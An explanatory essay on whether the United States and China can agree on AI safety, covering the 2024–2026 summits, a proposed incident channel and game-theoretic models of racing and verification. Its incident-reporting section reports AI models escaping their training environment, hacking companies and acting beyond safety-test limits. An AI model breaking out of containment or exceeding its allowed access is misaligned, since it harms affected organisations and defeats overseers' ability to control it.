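# Can the United States and China agree on AI safety when neither trusts the other to inspect its AI companies?

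## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China make the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and since 2024 their governments have occasionally discussed the dangers. Both may want limits on dangerous AI, but a limit is of little use to either government unless it can believe that the other country's companies obey it. Those companies are mostly private, and they guard their methods from competitors and foreign governments. Checking that they comply might require letting the rival country's officials inspect them.

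Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The best-known American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the world's most powerful models, and reports that observers see China as slightly behind.

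A company trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file, and whoever copies the file has the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations. The most advanced models need specialised chips in large data centres, which an outsider could in principle find and count more easily than copies of a file.

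Verification is any process that gives one party evidence that another is keeping its commitments. Satellite photographs can provide some of that evidence. On-site inspection, where people enter a facility, is the most intrusive kind of verification.

Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for AI of every kind. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, and some news reports of the talks confuse the two meanings. A headline about "superintelligence incidents" may therefore be about an ordinary commercial model misbehaving.

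The diplomatic record is short, and no meeting produced a signed agreement on AI. Both governments published a few of the commitments they made, but others are known only from what one American official told reporters.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed to government talks on AI in November 2023, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus (2024) reported that it ended without concrete decisions, deliverables or a joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation called the session "candid and constructive", while the Chinese delegation called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

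That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and made the first substantive commitment, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter post on the later talks, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes the pledge as a result of the Geneva session. The pledge covers only this military decision. It does not limit how companies in either country build, train or release models, and the leaders set no procedure for verifying it.

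Formal talks then lapsed until May 2026, a gap the newsletter calls a two-year freeze, but unofficial talks continued. Brookings, a Washington think tank, runs a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings (2026) says explicitly that mutual interest, not mutual trust, kept that dialogue going through periods of tension.

### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Anthropic had given a limited release to Mythos, a model highly capable of cyberattacks. This had changed how people in both capitals discussed AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. She says they later began to worry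 that American firms would build strong cyber tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

The official Chinese account of what the leaders agreed is two paragraphs long. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two heads of state had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. He added that the two countries should work together to develop and govern the technology, but gave no agenda or date for the dialogue.

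The fuller account came from the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who has led on the subject since. The newsletter reports that he ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks. Beijing had confirmed neither the timing nor the aim when the newsletter appeared. Lim and Kok wrote in September that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue in May but had not formalised it. The Beijing result seems best described as an agreement to talk, with nothing yet set up.

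In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubts that the two countries would be holding talks if China were ahead, and speaks of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails before rolling them out to the world. The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom the newsletter quotes, had already objected to roughly this. She welcomed exchanges on incident reporting and on methods for evaluating models, but wrote that China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Her objection to the US writing the rules alone would apply at least as strongly to the US alone checking compliance.

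In the following months, researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) observed that China had not yet published a clear agenda of its own for the dialogue, which left the United States to set much of the agenda.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The two countries were at odds over AI in the weeks before the next summit. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. China called the accusation groundless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was criticised in both countries when he called for a slowdown to allow more work on safety. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy"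 to help China win, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help America win.

Preparations went ahead regardless. Reuters reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, was asking Chinese counterparts for their views on American proposals. Meanwhile, China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and a blog with ties to state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to American and Chinese models.

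On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and might next meet in about two months. Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The system was still only an American proposal, and he did not explain how it would work.

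Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later. The two leaders' public remarks on 24 September gave little sign of a deal. Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for ensuring that its development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Late on 25 September, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, were still writing that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

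Hours later the White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published a matching text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passage from each.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
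| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | the same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second commitment | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | the same words, with "AI" for "SI" |

These are the best-documented commitments in the record. The two governments each endorsed their own version, and the wording is so similar that negotiators must have agreed on it together. The versions differ trivially on dates, with the American one allowing a meeting before November and the Chinese one specifying the month.

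The difference over the name is odder. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" from then on, but the Chinese version of the same paragraph uses "AI" every time. The failure of this first attempt at a common term is harmless, but an agreement with real obligations would have to define terms like "frontier model" and "training run" identically in both languages.

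Neither passage in the September texts defines "incident", their most important term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet leaves it undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would owe the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

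American officials moved quickly to limit what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China was more positive. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

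Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported this on 2 October, along with his announcement of a voluntary domestic accord that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed. His refusal does not formally cancel the September texts, since a government can exchange views and keep a line open for emergencies while declining any joint project on safety. But it does suggest reading those texts as narrowly as their wording permits.

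### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the most detailed public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two countries would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and use a direct channel to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving either country's models. Both governments had announced the channel in September, but it was still under development. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent gave no start date or details of how alerts would work. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan also included no commitment to slow AI development.

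Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their public positions had not changed since September. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

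BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item on a financial news site, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't indicate what these would be. It also reports Trump saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition. According to the same item, the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters reported two days later that the fate of the truce appeared to be waiting for the leaders' next meeting. Without a text from either government, the item is weak evidence of an agreement on guardrails.

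The other claim is better sourced and more specific. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him describing the scope inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

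The first version would apply even to a single drone choosing a target. The other two would apply only to major operations, and neither defines "major". Military planners on either side would want to know which version their president had accepted. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

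The two governments published nearly identical sentences in September, but the military pledge from the November meeting in Shenzhen has no agreed text to consult in a dispute over what the presidents promised. The pledge rests on Bessent's account. Press reports attribute to Xi only the broader appeal for human control that he had already made in Washington. China may well understand the pledge as Bessent does, since it would be consistent with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which Chinese scholars such as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had proposed extending.

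### No inspection so far

No AI commitment announced so far gives either government a right to inspect the other's companies. The AI passages of the September texts provide for exchanges of views and a communication channel, and each side chooses what to share through them. Bessent's plan for sharing test practices concerns how to evaluate models in general. It would not require Anthropic or DeepSeek to show a foreign official a particular model or its test results. The companies also have no formal role in the arrangement, as Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok.

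The presidents' next meeting, their fourth of 2026, is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, the known business for that meeting is mostly trade: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a broader multilateral commitment in Miami is unlikely, but the two leaders could still put the Shenzhen pledge in writing.

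## Why each side is tempted to keep racing

The commitments of 2026 required little of the two countries, since neither promised to build AI more slowly. A pacing agreement, which limits how fast developers advance AI capabilities, would require much more. Each government would have to hold back its own companies without being sure that the other was doing the same. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when holding back would be rational and how well each government would have to be able to check on the other.

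### Two versions of the race

Suppose each country can either restrain its AI companies or let them race. The payoffs below are invented. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 2 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, even though both would have preferred the 2 they would get by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

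AI companies face a similar problem. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic argued in a report on pausing AI development that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report therefore makes any pause conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification.

The dilemma depends on the 5 in the table, which represents a belief that a country racing alone would win something valuable and survive. Suppose instead that any racing, even by one country, creates a 10% chance of a disaster, such as humans losing control of a powerful AI system, in which each country would lose 40 points. The expected loss is 4 points, which must be subtracted from each country's score in every cell where at least one country races.

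| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 2, 2 | −4, 1 |
| US races | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If the rival races, racing is still the best response, because it pays −3 and restraint pays −4. But if the rival restrains, restraint now pays 2 and racing pays only 1. This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to cheat but each is afraid of restraining alone. With these numbers, a country should restrain if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Wagman (2026) likewise says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

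If a disaster would be this bad, the first game becomes the second once its chance exceeds 7.5%. Which game a government thinks it is in depends on its own beliefs about that chance and about whether the winner would suffer along with everyone else. A government that thinks the leading country could control whatever it built will stay in the first game.

The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. A government that is deeply afraid of AI will still race if it thinks its rival isn't afraid, because it expects the rival to race regardless. The exchange of views on risks that Trump and Xi agreed to in September therefore has some use. Evidence of danger could change the two governments' incentives to race, but only if it convinced both of them.

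### How likely detection must be

Verification has to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American and Chinese researchers among others, describes it as a way to pursue shared commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them. In an assurance game, that confidence is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification must also make cheating not worth the risk, because a country that feels sure of its rival's restraint has the most to gain by cheating.

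Say that a country gains G if it cheats and nobody detects it, and loses L if the other side catches it in time, both measured against honest compliance. If p is the probability of timely detection, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G/(G + L).

In the first table, cheating raises a country's payoff from 2 to 5, so G = 3. If getting caught only restarts the race, the cheater's payoff drops from 2 to 1, so L = 1, and timely detection must be at least 75% likely to deter cheating. If sanctions or trade pressure raise L to 9, a 25% chance is enough.

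These percentages are illustrative, because nobody can measure G and L for the real race. But the chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on what a government believes about winning. A government that expects a decisive victory from cheating, with G = 30 and L = 1, would need to face a 97% chance of detection to be deterred.

The probability p is the chance of detecting a violation at any point while it lasts, so no single check has to reach the threshold. Four independent checks that each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation together have a 76% chance. But real checks are seldom independent. For example, inspections of declared sites would all miss a project at an undeclared one.

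Heavy penalties can also fall on honest countries, a risk the formula leaves out. Suppose L = 9 and an honest country has a 10% chance of being punished because of a false alarm. Its expected payoff from the agreement falls from 2 to 1.1, hardly better than the 1 it would get from an open race. Harsh punishment can make up for weak detection only if accusations are nearly always right.

### How fast detection must be

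Breakout time is how long a side that breaks an agreement needs to gain an advantage the other cannot undo. The other side must both detect the violation and respond in less time than that, or detecting it is of no use. To respond, it must confirm the evidence, decide what to do and, if all else fails, restart its own halted projects, which could take months.

During the Cold War, a country that fell behind could usually recover. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column against slowing down, Thiessen (2026) points out that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that falls behind in AI may be unable to catch up, because better AI helps its owner build the next generation sooner.

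Suppose a country working in secret needs a year to gain a decisive lead at an ordinary pace of research. If the other country takes three months to detect the violation and three more to respond, it has six months to spare. If AI triples the speed of the cheating country's research, the same lead takes four months, and the response comes two months too late. The lead could take even less time, since each improvement may speed up the next.

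Some of this acceleration has already happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. Fist, Khan and colleagues were more cautious in August. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development. Acceleration of any size is worrying for verification, because inspectors and diplomats will probably not speed up to match it.

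One remedy is to lengthen breakout time. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If both countries enforced such a wait, a cheater would have to violate it to get ahead quickly, and inspectors would have one more violation to look for. Anthropic's own wait does little to reassure China, since Chinese officials cannot check it.

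### When knowing more makes the race worse

Two rivals can be in more danger when each knows how far the other has got. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each of the n teams in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team is equally happy for a rival to win, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

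The table gives the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, under three assumptions about what teams know. Safety levels cannot go above 1. The last column gives an example with two teams, complete enmity and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(ne) | 0% |
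| Its own capability, c | c/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 33% |
| Every team's capability | leader's lead over the second team, divided by e | 42% |

Greater enmity and additional teams make every version of the race more dangerous. In the example, increasing the number of teams from two to four raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50% when nobody knows anything.

Information does harm because it lets teams see how close the race is. A team that knows it is slightly behind can win by cutting safety. The leader knows this too, so it cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. If the lead is almost zero, so is the leader's safety level. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that argues the United States should move fast, also says that a tight race is the most dangerous.

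The ranking in the table does not always hold. When enmity is lower and capability varies little between teams, knowing everyone's capability can be somewhat safer than knowing only one's own. A large and well-known lead also lets the leader be as careful as it likes. But the general warning applies to AI inspections, because the two countries' companies seem fairly close and the enmity is considerable. If an inspector reported that the rival was three weeks behind, both governments could be frightened into taking fewer safety precautions.

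The model contains no agreement, so teams can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take. Under an agreement, information also helps to catch cheats, a benefit that appears in the formula for p but not in the model. Inspections should therefore reveal as much as possible about compliance and as little as possible about progress. In practice the two overlap. For example, a company that shows it has kept within a limit on training compute also reveals something about the size of its models.

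### What leaders say they want

The most optimistic American view of the race hardly fits either table. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that in September Trump played down calls to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he is sure of winning, he may prefer an open race to mutual restraint, which would change the 1 in the first table to a 3 or a 4. Game theorists call this deadlock. Inspection cannot help in that case, because one side doesn't want the deal that the inspectors would be checking. But Trump's public boasts may not match his private estimate, and he approved an incident channel less than two weeks later.

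Fear of losing can drive each side as strongly as hope of winning. In Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that racing for AI supremacy is misguided. But they say the participants believe that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the country in second place could face annihilation if war broke out.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appears to see an assurance game, in which he would like everyone to be restrained but won't go first. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees in October about three proposals for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which retells the story, says he favoured an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy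 Agency that would inspect all the leading companies. He called dominance by one company "terrible", but reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. Those competitors include American companies, so a deal between the two governments would also have to restrain rivals within each country.

Amodei's September essay proposes a slowdown in three steps, which need not come strictly in order: giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. But he also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, and he wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,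 Part 2* (2026), calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

Pairing chip controls with a safety agreement makes sense to Washington. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without losing the race, and chip controls might preserve the US lead. Beijing sees the same pairing as a request to slow down and stay behind.

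Chinese officials and commentators said as much within days. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts that Chinese cooperation is needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

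Some of this is propaganda, and Amodei does not speak for the US government, but Xiang's objection is serious. Both tables above give China and the United States 2 points each for mutual restraint, but a freeze that left American companies ahead indefinitely could be worth less to China than racing. China would then refuse the freeze, even if inspectors could enforce it well. Salib (2026) also concludes, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

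### Whether China is racing at all

The case for speed assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence for this is mixed. Chinese companies compete near the frontier, and Castillo and Chan write that by some measures their models are as capable as American ones. Some also aim to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that this was his company's ultimate goal.

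The Chinese government appears to have different priorities. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) contrasts American companies, which use huge amounts of computing power to pursue the most advanced AI, with a Chinese push to spread cheaper, open-source models around the world. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers describe China's AI regulations as the world's most extensive and detailed, with mandatory registration and testing of models. A government racing as fast as it could would be unlikely to burden its own companies like this, although the Carnegie researchers add that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation. The evidence suggests a government that wants to profit from AI and stay close to the leader, though it does not rule out a secret project.

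In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the idea of a race by asking which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei gives too little support for treating a Chinese lead as a grave danger, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also affect which country is stronger. If Bauschard is right, G is smaller than many American officials suppose, and the detection rate an agreement would need is lower too.

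China may also be less able to race alone than the payoff tables assume. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI without a deal, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and questions whether China could overtake that country. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international slowdown.

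This would give the United States some room to slow down first, but only while its lead lasted. Chinese companies could catch up with a rival that had stopped even if they weren't aiming for superintelligence. Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

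Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing. A pause could be a convincing signal, because a government that only wanted to win would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. But Washington could learn from China's response only if it had a way to tell whether Chinese companies had also slowed down.

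## Commitments simple enough to need little inspection

A slowdown is hard to check, so some proposals leave it for later and start with a promise so plainly in both countries' interest that neither needs much proof that the other is keeping it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei outlined such a sequence to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

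A self-enforcing commitment is a promise each side would keep out of self-interest, even if it could not check the other. Promises differ in how sure a country must be that its rival will comply before complying makes sense. That threshold was 50% in the assurance game above, but it is zero for a self-enforcing commitment, because the country would behave the same way even if it knew that its rival was cheating. For example, an air force would still train its pilots to avoid collisions if the other side's pilots were reckless.

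### Altman's one page

Sam Altman has made the boldest claim that an agreement could be simple. He told Fortune in September that Trump and Xi would share a Nobel Peace Prize if they could agree on something that "should be easy to agree to". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, a sceptical article from the same month, quotes him as adding, "This is like a one-page document."

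Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, gives the fullest account of what the page would contain. It starts from the principle that neither country should take more than a certain level of risk in developing AI. Altman accepts that each country fears the other getting superintelligence first, but he thinks neither should risk losing control of AI to win. When Fortune asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that continuously upgrades itself, would be enough, he said it probably would not.

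Under his own terms, developers must meet rules on "development and testing and monitoring alignment standards" "before anyone proceeds". (Alignment means getting a model to do what its developers intend.) The two countries or an international body would also provide oversight, so that neither country can seize power or ignore the rules.

The principle of Altman's agreement can be stated on a page, but the oversight is more complicated. The overseer must know which models each company is training, which tests it has run and whether the results are genuine. Most of that information is held inside private companies, so the agreement still depends on deciding who may inspect them. A short treaty can fail if it leaves this out. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a few pages long and has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for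 nearly two decades.

"A certain level of risk" also has to be measured. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, an argument backed by evidence that people can control and monitor the model. But the developer writes the safety case, and an outsider would need access to the model and internal records to judge it.

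OpenAI seems to recognise that simple commitments still need an organisation to support them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May the company suggested a global body that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. One way to build it would be to link the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, with similar institutes abroad. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the company released proposals for international standards on 21 September.

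*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) disputes Altman's claim. American officials had wanted a joint working group of technically expert officials with authority to negotiate, and at least one round of talks dedicated to AI before Xi's visit. After many delays, they had to discuss AI in a meeting about trade. If it takes months to arrange talks between the right people, agreeing on a threshold for acceptable risk will probably take longer.

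### Keeping humans in charge of weapons

The 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons comes closest to being self-enforcing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country's decision depended on the other doing the same. The two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but each already had its own reasons for the policy. A government that let software launch its missiles would risk a war it had not chosen, whatever its rival did.

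Self-interest does not always favor keeping humans in control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Perimeter kept human officers in the loop, but a government that feared it could not strike back in time might come to see further automation as the safer choice.

Each government would struggle to detect a breach by the other. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot read the software in a command bunker, so the evidence would have to come from a spy, a defector or the launch itself. This matters little while both governments want to keep the promise anyway, but for the same reason the pledge changed little. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and American officials had been publicly urging China to follow suit, so the main American gain was China's endorsement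 of the same principle.

The pledge on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is harder to keep. In a fight between drone swarms, the side that waits for human approval may lose to the side that doesn't, so each country's best policy depends on what it expects the other to do. Wreckage would rarely show whether a person had approved the target. Commanders could also comply in name only by having one officer approve hundreds of machine recommendations an hour.

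jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Both countries can keep the pledge while giving up almost nothing if it means only that no computer may start a war, but if it covers every strike, it would change how both design weapons, and each would want proof that the other was keeping it.

### Reporting incidents

The proposed incident channel would require each government to warn the other promptly about serious AI accidents. Several happened last summer. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch describes how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini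 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their safety tests.

Suppose a runaway American model broke into a Chinese bank. The bank's defenders would trace the attack to American computers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. Both governments would want Washington to explain what had happened before Beijing retaliated. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, told Lim and Kok that a mechanism for communicating in such a crisis requires the two sides only to acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities", not to establish strategic trust first. He wants designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early.

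His argument works best for accidents that the other country is bound to notice. If an incident stays inside one company, the government will be tempted to stay silent, because reporting it could embarrass the government, reveal what the model can do and point the rival towards a weakness. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. A contained AI accident produces no fallout for other countries to detect, so a rival would usually learn of it only from a leak, a victim or a spy. A government may also fail to report an accident because its companies have not noticed it or have not told the government.

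False reports are a problem too. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could call and falsely blame a runaway model. Because that claim would be easy to make, the victim would have good reason to ask for logs or other evidence, and the simple channel would begin to need verification.

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the channel is for now only an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Both men are economic officials, and neither could tell from a server log whether a model had escaped. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out chip export controls. That omission may help the channel survive the next trade dispute.

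### Keeping dangerous models from third parties

Bessent's first stated aim for the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A terrorist with a new pathogen or a criminal gang with an expert hacking model could harm either country. A promise to keep models from such groups is almost self-enforcing for companies that sell access to their models but keep the weights secret, because they already want to prevent theft.

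A promise to withhold dangerous models would burden China more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download the weights, modify them and use them without the developer's knowledge. The promise would therefore restrict the main way Chinese companies compete, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to make it as an attempt to hold China back. The American approach also excludes Chinese institutions. Washington has limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States, so a Chinese bank cannot use it to find its own weaknesses.

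Open models have one large advantage for an agreement, though. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect and test them, so neither country has to trust the other's account. Laboratories in each country can check the other's open models on their own computers. Both countries have started testing open models. The US testing office has examined DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

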